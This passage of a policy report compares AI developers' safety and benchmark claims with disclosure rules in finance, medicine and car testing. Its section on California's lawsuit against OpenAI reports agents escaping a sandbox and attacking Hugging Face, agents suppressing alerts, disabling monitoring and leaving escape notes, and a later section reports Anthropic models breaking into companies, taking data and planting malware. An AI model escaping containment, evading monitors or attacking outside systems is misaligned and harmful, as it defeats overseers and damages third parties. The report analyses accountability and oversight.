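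Other developers' promises are also open to interpretation. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that users had already been using a new model. Outsiders could not settle the question without the unpublished tests.

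SB 53 holds developers to their own promises, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. An auditor could find that Anthropic had followed it perfectly and still learn little about safety. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to write the technical standards. That is a good argument against detailed statutes, but it doesn't justify letting the companies write the standards alone.

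### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act concentrates on what developers tell regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must document their testing and give the records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and developers that sign its safety chapter must write and follow a safety framework.

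Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, about Anthropic's reported annualized figure in early 2026, 3% would be $600 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Advertisements to EU consumers fall under separate consumer law, which lets courts and authorities require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that have not yet reached the market, so it may not cover a developer's claims about experiments on unreleased models.

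### People v. OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over what the company had said about such experiments. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack showed OpenAI's assurances to be misleading.

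| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face. |
| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout that causes real damage. | It used a flawed and exploitable environment, and has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. |
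| It monitored its models robustly. | It had alarming gaps in its monitoring. |
| It put appropriate safeguards in place throughout development. | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and training, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. |

No court has ruled on the state's allegations, but some of the strongest support for them comes from OpenAI itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

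The state may also argue that OpenAI had warnings. In August, several states sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which quotes accounts of agents leaving notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints and of monitoring systems being disconnected during earlier tests.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own report to the attorney general and counts losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. It can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of tests. But if OpenAI really told the public that its sandboxes would prevent harmful escapes, one such escape is enough to refute that claim. The state also says that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which could support an argument that it misled people by omission.

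Bonta sued under two laws, and the allegations about misleading statements fall under the first, California's Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The second claim, public nuisance, concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing posed to others, so the state could win it even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

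The state wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Each defendant would owe $250,000 if the court counted 100 misleading statements, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who saw them.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. These claims may be true, but they don't address whether the earlier assurances were accurate when OpenAI made them.

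In court, OpenAI would have better arguments. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases the assurances, but a judge will look at the exact words. "Robust monitoring" could pass as vague praise, while "constant oversight" is closer to a factual claim. A statement accurate in 2025 might also have become false by the summer of 2026, so the state would have to match each statement to what was happening at the time. It would also have to show that each statement covered experimental models and not only products on sale.

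OpenAI has warned for nearly a decade that AI could carry out cyberattacks, and the state cites those warnings as proof that the company knew the danger. OpenAI can reply that people who had read the warnings and its system cards would not have believed its containment was perfect. That reply is weaker for people who saw only the company's assurances.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California relied heavily on information the company had published voluntarily, which could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Keeping quiet has risks too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about further incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes that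 it has been uncooperative. If the state is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power has not yet seen all the evidence he considers necessary.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic's public offering gives investors new ways to sue over its statements. A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove the company knew about the error. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

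The directors and banks therefore have a strong reason to ask for evidence before the company publishes a claim. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also routinely ask companies to support factual boasts in a draft prospectus. Anthropic's "fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" is the kind of statement they ask companies to support. Anthropic might never have been asked to support a similar boast in a launch post.

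The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus offer some protection, because investors can't easily complain about a danger that the company described. But courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic told investors that its models can recognise tests, which limits how well it can assess their safety. That warning protects the company, but critics could quote it if a later launch post describes test results without the same caution.

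Anthropic's launch posts, system cards and risk reports matter to investors in its shares, which now trade every day. Under Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over misleading public statements made in connection with buying or selling securities. They must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and that the statement caused them to lose money. The rule already covered Anthropic's private share sales, but a public company has many more shareholders, and they can sue together when the share price falls.

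Many safety claims are opinions, such as Anthropic's judgement that a risk is "low". In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case under Section 11, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts that undermine the basis a reasonable investor would expect the opinion to have. Many courts apply the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

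For safety claims, this comes close to requiring substantiation. An investor who reads that the risk is "low" might assume that Anthropic's monitoring is reliable. METR's October review, which drew on examples withheld from the public, suggested otherwise. If a serious incident later exposed weak monitoring and the share price fell, investors would probably cite that review. They would still have to show that the omission mattered to investors and, under Rule 10b-5, that Anthropic misled people knowingly or recklessly.

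For now, most buyers in the offering have no loss to recover. Section 11 compensates them for a fall below the price they paid, counting no more than the $83 offer price, and Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above that on December 4. Securities law protects investors rather than users, so a false safety claim that never affects the share price gives shareholders no case, even if it harms people who relied on it.

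## What could AI developers take from the rules on investment track records?

Shareholders can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, but securities law mostly leaves the company to decide how its launch posts present test results. Investment managers advertise past returns much as AI developers advertise benchmark scores, but they must follow detailed rules on how they do it.

The rules exist because a true figure can mislead if the manager was free to choose it. Suppose a manager has no skill, and each of 32 client accounts has an even chance of beating the market in any year. Each account then has a 1 in 32 chance of beating it five years in a row. If the accounts are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one does, and the manager can advertise that one.

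The manager can also choose which period to advertise. A fund that loses 20%, then gains 5%, then gains 30% has grown by 9% over three years, but by 36.5% over the last two. Simulations give the manager the most freedom, because he or she can try hundreds of trading rules on old prices and advertise the one that would have made the most money. Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and OpenAI's "maximum at any effort" gave those companies a similar choice.

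### The SEC's marketing rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote its advertising rule for investment advisers in December 2020. The new rule (SEC, *Investment Adviser Marketing*, 2021) covers about 13,700 registered firms. An adviser may not state a material fact unless it reasonably believes it could substantiate the fact if the SEC asked. Performance figures must meet several further conditions.

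An adviser that shows gross returns, before fees, must show net returns, after fees, at least as prominently. Both figures must cover the same period and use the same method. Fees make a large difference over time. After ten years, $10,000 growing by 8% a year becomes about $21,600, but if fees reduce the growth to 6%, it becomes about $17,900.

The adviser must also give results for the past one, five and ten years, with equal prominence. Each period must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If the portfolio is younger than one of these periods, the adviser gives results for its whole life instead. Private funds are exempt from this requirement.

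An adviser that advertises the results of a portfolio similar to the service it is selling must include the results of all such portfolios. It may leave some out only if doing so does not make the results materially better. An adviser that shows the results of only part of a portfolio, such as its technology shares, must provide or offer the results of the whole. The SEC calls these partial results extracted performance.

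Hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved. It includes projections and backtests, which apply a strategy to data from a past period when nobody was using it. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies to ensure they suit the audience, explains the criteria and assumptions, and gives enough information for readers to understand the risks and limitations.

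In a 2000 case against Schield Management, the SEC stated that calling backtested returns "hypothetical" did not fully convey their limitations. In a 1996 case against Leeb Investment Advisers, it objected to a backtest because the trading program had changed during the period and some of its strategies had not been available at the start.

An investment firm can advertise results achieved at another firm only if the people mainly responsible for them now manage its own accounts and the old accounts are similar enough to be relevant. It must include all the old accounts that were managed in much the same way, though it can leave some out if that doesn't make the results look better. It must also disclose that the results come from another firm.

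The rule also requires an adviser that cites an outside rating to disclose who produced it, when, what period it covers and whether the adviser paid for it.

The SEC's staff have since relaxed some of these requirements. According to *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of SEC staff answers without legal force, an adviser can show an extract's gross return alone if it also shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently. The staff recognised that calculating some portfolio statistics after fees may be impossible or confusing. Rules for AI would need similar adjustments, since nobody could write sensible cost or default-setting requirements for every kind of test at the first attempt.

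### Titan's 2,700%

The first case under the new rule was against Titan Global Capital Management, which sold investment strategies through a phone app. The SEC (2023) charged it with advertising "annualized" returns as high as 2,700% for its cryptocurrency strategy.

*5 Takeaways From SEC's First Marketing Rule Action* (Kanter, Monaco and Cruz, 2023) quotes the findings in the order. Titan calculated a 21% return for August 10 to 31, 2021, on a hypothetical account in which no trading took place, then assumed that the strategy would earn 21% every three weeks for a year.

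A three-week return of about 21% is consistent with the annualised figure of 2,700%. A year contains about 17.4 three-week periods, and 1.21 to the power of 17.4 is about 27.6, a gain of roughly 2,650%. A three-week return slightly above 21% would give 2,700%. By the same formula, a three-week return of 10% becomes about 425% a year, so annualising greatly magnified the effect of a few good weeks on the headline figure.

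Titan did publish some caveats, behind links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record", that the calculation used short-term results and was "not indicative of future expectations". The SEC found that this information was not as clear and prominent as the 2,700% figure, and that Titan had not explained how likely it thought the assumption was to hold.

Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $1,050,052, including an $850,000 penalty, and the SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025) reports that the money compensated 19,164 investors for 99.99% of their losses. That averages about $54 each, so few of them would have had much reason to sue on their own.

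### Composites and records that move

The SEC's rule does not forbid annualising three weeks of results, but a voluntary standard from CFA Institute, a nonprofit association of investment professionals, does. Its *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) prohibits annualising returns for periods shorter than a year. Firms that choose to follow the standards must apply them across the whole firm, and can't claim to comply "except for" particular rules.

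The central idea is the composite, a group of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy. Every actual, fee-paying account over which the firm has investment discretion must belong to at least one composite. The composite's return is an average weighted by the money in each account. Suppose a firm has three accounts:

| Account | Size | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | +20% |
| B | $4 million | +5% |
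| C | $5 million | −2% |

Their combined gain is $300,000 on $10 million, so the composite return is 3%. The firm must report that 3%, even though it could truthfully say that one client earned 20%. If client C leaves, the losses stay in the historical record up to the last full period in which the firm managed the account. The firm can't retroactively redefine the composite to exclude C.

A firm must initially show at least five years of annual results, or results for every year since the composite began if the composite is newer. It then adds a year at a time until it shows at least ten. It shows each year's return beside that of a suitable market benchmark, if one exists, and must disclose any change of benchmark. It must not join simulated past results to actual ones.

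A manager must meet four conditions to carry a record to a new firm. Substantially all of the people who made the investment decisions must have moved, the decision process must remain largely intact and independent, the new firm must have the supporting records, and the record must have no break. If there is a break but the other conditions hold, the new firm can show the periods before and after it but must keep them separate.

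A firm that finds a material error must send the corrected report to current clients who received the faulty one and make every reasonable effort to reach prospective clients who did. It must disclose the correction for at least a year.

Verification by an outsider is optional, but a firm that has not been verified must say so in its reports. Verifiers check whether the firm has designed its policies to meet the standards and applied them across the firm. CFA Institute requires verified firms to state that verification provides no assurance about the accuracy of any specific performance report. A firm can pay for a separate examination of a particular composite (a group of portfolios with a similar strategy). The same distinction would help with AI audits, where "independently assessed" can refer to a company's procedures or to one particular number.

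### Counterparts for AI

Several recent papers propose disclosure rules for AI that resemble parts of this system:

- *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks to show legal compliance disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone tested for contamination and when the benchmark was last substantially updated.
- *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that models built with substantial public computing support report scores on a specified set of benchmarks, along with the harness, prompts and tools.
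- *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests that leaderboards publish a structured list of test conditions beside each score and group results that share the same benchmark settings and harness, so that like-for-like comparisons are easy to see. A leaderboard could do this without rerunning any model.
- *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) borrows directly from financial reporting. It proposes itemised, auditable reports of what developers spend on building and testing models.

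These proposals deal more with test conditions and costs than with the selection of results, which is the main concern of the investment rules. The following table extends the comparison with this report's own analysis, not the papers' proposals.

| Rule for investment managers | Possible counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Show net returns beside gross returns | Show the score at the default setting, and the cost, beside the best score |
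| Report the same periods every time | Report the same benchmarks at every launch, including any on which the model got worse |
| Include all comparable accounts | Include every run and variant from which the headline score could have come |
| Offer the whole portfolio's results with an extract | Give the score on the full benchmark with any score on a subset |
| Explain the assumptions behind hypothetical results | Put test conditions beside the score, and keep test results apart from results in real use |
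| Do not annualise less than a year of results | Do not turn a brief test into a claim about long-term use |
| Carry over a record only if the people and process came too | Use a score from another version or company only with evidence that it applies to the product on sale |
| Disclose who produced a rating and who paid | Name the outside assessor, the date and any payment |

Some of these rules would have changed claims that developers have made. Anthropic could not have cited an unnamed security firm. Workado could not have advertised 98.3% without evidence that the result carried over to its customers' marketing copy. Meta would have had to publish the results of all 27 variants, or show that leaving some out did not make the one it chose look better.

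The rule on net returns has the least exact counterpart in AI. An investment firm can subtract its fees from its returns because both are amounts of money, but a developer can't subtract dollars from a benchmark score. It can still report what customers would pay to get that score, and what score they would get at the setting most of them use.

### A launch table, rewritten

Suppose a developer launches a coding model and advertises a score of 86% on a 500-task benchmark, compared with 73% for its previous model and 78% for a rival. All three numbers are real, but the comparison is unfair because the 86% is the best of five runs at the new model's highest reasoning setting, while the other two figures are averages at the default setting.

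Under rules like those for investment managers, the developer would choose the comparison models before testing and keep the same ones until the next launch. It would run every model five times at each setting in the same harness, and publish the whole set. The result might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Measure | New model | Previous model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | | | |
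| Coding benchmark, default setting: average (range) | 79% (77–81%) | 73% (71–75%) | 78% (76–80%) |
| Coding benchmark, highest setting: average (range) | 84% (82–86%) | 76% (74–78%) | 82% (80–84%) |
| Cost per solved task, default setting | $0.76 | $0.55 | $0.64 |
| Cost per solved task, highest setting | $3.69 | $1.58 | $2.32 |
| Long-task benchmark, default setting: average | 41% | 44% | 47% |
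| **Real use** | | | |
| Code changes that customers kept, four-week trial | 58% | 55% | Not measured |

The new model's eight-point lead over the rival shrinks to one point at the default setting and two at the highest, and each solved task costs more at both settings. Its 13-point improvement over the previous model shrinks to six or eight points. The launch table also omitted the long-task benchmark, on which the new model did worst of the three.

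The results from real use need their own caveats. If the developer sampled 2,000 code changes for each model, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about 6% of the time. The four-week trial is also short, and customers may keep code with errors they haven't noticed. The developer should therefore report "58% over four weeks" and add later months' results as they come in, instead of using the trial to predict a year of use.

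Developers could also weight benchmark scores by usage, as investment firms weight returns by money. If 90% of customers' tasks run at the default setting and 10% at the highest, the weighted score is 79.5%, which describes what customers get far better than 86% does. The weights would have to come from the developer's own usage logs, so an outside assessor should check them.

This table takes more space than a headline, and a developer could still lead with its best figure. But readers would see the default score and the cost at the same size, not in a footnote. Producing the table would add little expense. Based on SEC figures, the first-year cost of the agency's performance rules is about $673 million, or roughly $50,000 per affected adviser, and a frontier developer has much more money than most of those advisers.

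### A developer's own track record

A launch table covers one model. Investment clients also look at the firm's history, and a developer could publish something similar about its claims, listing each one with its date, the evidence at the time and whatever people learned later. Three entries for OpenAI might read:

| Date of claim | Claim | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath | In April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version, which OpenAI had tuned differently |
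| February 2026 | Developers should use SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol | In the harness that gave Sol's score, Astra's best result was 62.7% |

Readers currently have to assemble this history from posts by several organisations. A better record would link to each correction from the page where the claim first appeared. It would also keep claims about retired models, as a composite keeps the results of closed accounts, and list claims that held up or that nobody has checked. Without the total number of claims, readers can't tell whether three corrections are three out of five or three out of 500.

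Developers could give probabilities as well as words in their risk ratings. If a developer assigned a 5% chance to each of 40 possible problems, about two should occur. If eight occurred, readers would have good reason to distrust its next estimate. This would work for ordinary failures such as security flaws, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide such a record.

The record should include incidents, with the date each one began, the date the developer found it, who found it and when the public learned of it. The delays between these dates show how well the developer's monitoring works. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own logs and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor's mistake had given the models internet access, and they took data in one break-in and left malware in another, according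 to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

Nobody detected those break-ins when they happened, so if Anthropic had published an incident record in good faith that spring, the record would have left them out. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to disclose such events. They compare the present arrangement to a company deciding whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit, and support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to evaluate developers' safety frameworks. The bill concerns safety rather than the presentation of scores, but an assessor with access to a developer's logs could also check an incident record.

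### Where the comparison breaks down

A model can train on a benchmark's questions before being tested on them, whereas a fund manager can't know next year's prices in advance. This contamination could inflate all of a developer's scores even if it published every run, variant and cost. The closest equivalent in finance is a backtest, because the manager already knows the old prices when designing the strategy. Scores on public benchmarks therefore deserve the suspicion that the SEC applies to hypothetical results, even though the model really did answer the questions.

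Full disclosure can also damage a test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that publishing more prompts and methods makes it harder to establish that models did not train on them. It recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence to affected companies and authorised reviewers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* similarly proposes disclosing how testers write and check questions without necessarily releasing the questions in use. The investment rules never had to deal with this problem, because an investor's account statement is equally good evidence after an auditor publishes it.

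AI benchmarks can also become unusable quickly. SWE-Bench Pro went from recommended to discredited in five months, while a stock index can serve as a comparison for decades. If a rule required the same tests at every launch, scores would soon be near 100% or nobody would trust them. When changing tests, a developer could run the old and new ones side by side for one launch and disclose the change, as investment firms must when they switch benchmarks. Scores on different benchmarks also can't be compared with each other, even if both are 80%, whereas a 10% return means the same thing in any fund.

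In one respect, AI developers have more to gain from a reliable record than fund managers do, because benchmark scores are more repeatable than investment returns. Past returns predict future returns poorly, partly because luck accounts for so much of a manager's success. In the example of 32 accounts, the one that won five years in a row still has only an even chance of winning in the sixth. Benchmark scores can be repeated more reliably, as Epoch AI's retests on GPQA Diamond showed, so a sound score for a fixed snapshot is useful evidence of how that snapshot will do next time on similar questions. However, the developer may replace the snapshot within weeks.

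Better figures help readers more than warnings do. The SEC found Titan's advertisement misleading even though Titan had stated that its results were "not indicative of future expectations". When the SEC adopted the marketing rule, it cited a study in which investors struggled to calculate fees and to answer questions about what they were paying, even when they had the information. A rule requiring the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to come from the same harness would probably have helped readers more than OpenAI's footnote did.

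*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* notes that a paper can disclose everything and still have used the wrong benchmark or a contaminated model. The investment rules have the same limit, since a firm can follow them fully while reporting the results of a bad strategy.

Enforcement would also be weaker. The SEC can demand an adviser's evidence and penalize it for breaking specific presentation rules, while no US regulator has written such rules for AI benchmark tables. CFA Institute's voluntary standards offer a more realistic model. It describes compliance as a "passport" for selling investment services around the world, and it encourages regulators to act against firms that falsely claim to comply. Large customers could likewise ask AI developers to follow a common standard before buying. If a developer advertised its compliance but left out its worst runs,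 it would be making a false statement of fact, which the FTC can already pursue.

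## What could AI developers take from medicine and car testing?

The investment rules mostly govern how a firm presents results it already has. Medical and car regulations also cover which tests a company must run, when it must choose them and who checks the results.

### Naming the main result in advance

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes. Before it starts, the drug company names one as the primary outcome, which decides whether the trial succeeded. If the company could choose afterwards, it would often find a favorable result even for a drug that does nothing. If a trial of such a drug measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

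The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register with the agency every trial they intend to use in support of an application, along with the planned methods. But doctors mostly saw what medical journals published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journal publications for 12 antidepressants.

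| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main result had not been significant, and the article highlighted a different one. Nine of them omitted the main result. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect by about a third. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

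Congress first required public registration of some trials in 1997, but medical journals had more leverage. From September 2005, leading journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. In the months before that deadline, the number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 (Pharmaceutical Executive, *Publish or Perish*). A 2007 law then required companies to submit summary results, including harmful side effects (Boston University, *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials*, 2019).

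Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022) and found that companies had reported 47% of the negative trials faithfully, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

The study can't show that registration caused the improvement, because it covers only 15 negative trials. Companies did not report eight of them faithfully. Five of those eight tested the same drug, vilazodone, and none of the five had a public registry number. Two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, did have registry numbers, but a journal article still presented their negative results as significant. Companies can still switch outcomes after registering a trial, but readers can use the registry to catch the switch.

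### What an AI developer could register

Before training ends, a developer could publish the tests it will report, the harness and settings, the number of runs, and the score that would count as success. It would then report the results of every listed test and label any others as exploratory. Readers could see which tests the developer had omitted, and such omissions are the hardest part of selective benchmark reporting to detect from outside.

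For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the developer decides whether to release the model. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called its thresholds for dangerous biological ability preliminary. A dated registration would have shown readers whether the company set them before or after seeing the model's scores.

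*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed proposal. Evaluators define their goals, choose and justify their methods, write a project plan, and deposit all of it in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They may depart from the plan if they explain why. The deposit can be private. An auditor could then still catch a switched outcome, but the public, like doctors before 2005, could not.

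Few evaluators seem to register their evaluations in advance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, and their field for a link to an advance registration was empty for every benchmark. The field is part of a new format the researchers created, so this doesn't prove that nobody registers. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) registered four success criteria, all of which had to be met, on October 1, 2026. Li logged an amendment about 15 hours later, before the released model had made any test predictions. If each criterion had an independent 5% chance of being met by luck, a developer who could advertise any one of them would have a 19% chance of a false success, while one who needed all four would have almost none.

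Medicine also has checklists for reporting a finished study, and researchers have started to adapt them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist called VERSIO-AI for academic studies that test off-the-shelf models. The STREAM standard covers chemical and biological tests in developers' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that developers included many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. A checklist improves how developers describe the tests they report, but it can't reveal tests they ran and left out.

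### Objections to registration

Li's example suggests that cost is a weak objection, since a small project managed it. Carro and colleagues argue that planning mostly moves work earlier and can prevent an expensive test from producing too little data to answer the question. Speed is a stronger objection, and they concede that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines. Still, a developer that releases a model every two months could reuse most of its plan from one launch to the next.

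A more serious problem is that AI tests are quick enough to run in secret and register afterwards. A company would struggle to do this with a drug trial, which takes months and involves hundreds of patients, but a benchmark may take an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes one solution. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. Developers can't fully copy this, because they have their models long before the public does. Carro and colleagues suggest that feedback on the plan would discourage late registration. If a reviewer can insist on changes, a developer that has already run the test may have to run a different one.

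Registration also creates a risk in AI that it doesn't create in medicine, because a developer that names a public benchmark months in advance can train the model for it. An independent body should therefore keep the questions, and the developer should name the test without having access to them.

Secrecy is easier to deal with. A developer that doesn't want rivals to see its plan can publish a hash, a short code computed from the document. Any change to the document produces a different code, so when the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan is the original. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for one such format, reports that adoption is close to zero. A developer could also publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, it would have to disclose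 every plan it had hashed.

### Approval for a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, based on evidence about those uses. Doctors may legally prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally may not promote them. Prescription drug advertisements must also present benefits and risks in fair balance.

Neurontin shows that a drug's promotion can mislead even when its label is accurate. The FDA approved it in 1993 as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, also promoted it for unapproved uses, including bipolar disorder, although a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better, according to the US Justice Department. In 2004 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million.

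It is harder to say what a general-purpose model is for, because people use the same model to write code, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, so doing this for 1,000 uses would take 300,000 tasks, each with a reliable check. A regulator would not have time to review them either. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about ten months of accepting it, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra.

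Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, goes further and argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. That rules out approving a model for everything, but a developer could still be asked to support each use that it advertises. A developer that promoted a dozen uses would need about 3,600 trials without a failure to meet the same 1% limit for each. Customers could still use the model for anything else, as doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

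Companies would therefore usually state a use for a product rather than for the model inside it. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. It judges whether many AI systems are high-risk by their intended purpose, which it defines partly by what the provider says in promotional material.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, show what testing for one use might involve. Their example is a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to give guidance to the public, a use for which no suitable safety benchmark exists. Their tool runs a fixed set of scenarios in which one AI model plays the user and another grades the conversation. To check that the tool measures something real, they compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. In the more reliable set-ups, an ordinary model's run outscored an altered copy's run at least 89%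 of the time.

For the ordinary models, scores from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. The researchers report that the difference fell to 0.9 points with nine runs, but those nine were among the ten in the average, so they were bound to be close to it. Based on how much single runs varied, a ten-run average has a standard error of roughly three points, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

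When the researchers compared two real candidates, Borealis and Gemma 3, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. They say their scores can be used to compare models under one fixed set-up, but not to certify a model as safe. If the ranking of two models can change within a single agency's tests, a developer needs far more evidence than a launch post usually contains to claim that its model is the "most aligned" in general.

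A fair-balance rule, which requires developers to show risks beside benefits, would be easier to adopt because they already have the information. Under such a rule, praise for GPT-6.2 Astra's code in the launch post would have to appear on the same page as the system card's finding that the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles, in text of similar size.

Secrecy is not much of an obstacle to borrowing from medicine. Navaie notes that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. For AI, Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, redacted publication, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. At every level the developer must record what it is withholding and why. Free-speech law is a bigger obstacle, at least in the US. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction, holding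 that free-speech protections barred the government from prosecuting truthful promotion of a lawful but unapproved use of a drug. A similar limit on AI advertising would probably face the same challenge, so US rules would have to rely on the requirement that companies can support their claims.

### Standard tests with spot checks

The fuel-economy label on a new car in the US is usually based on the manufacturer's own tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes the procedure, in which the car runs through set speed patterns on rollers in a laboratory. Manufacturers report the results, and the EPA confirms about 15–20% of them in its own laboratory.

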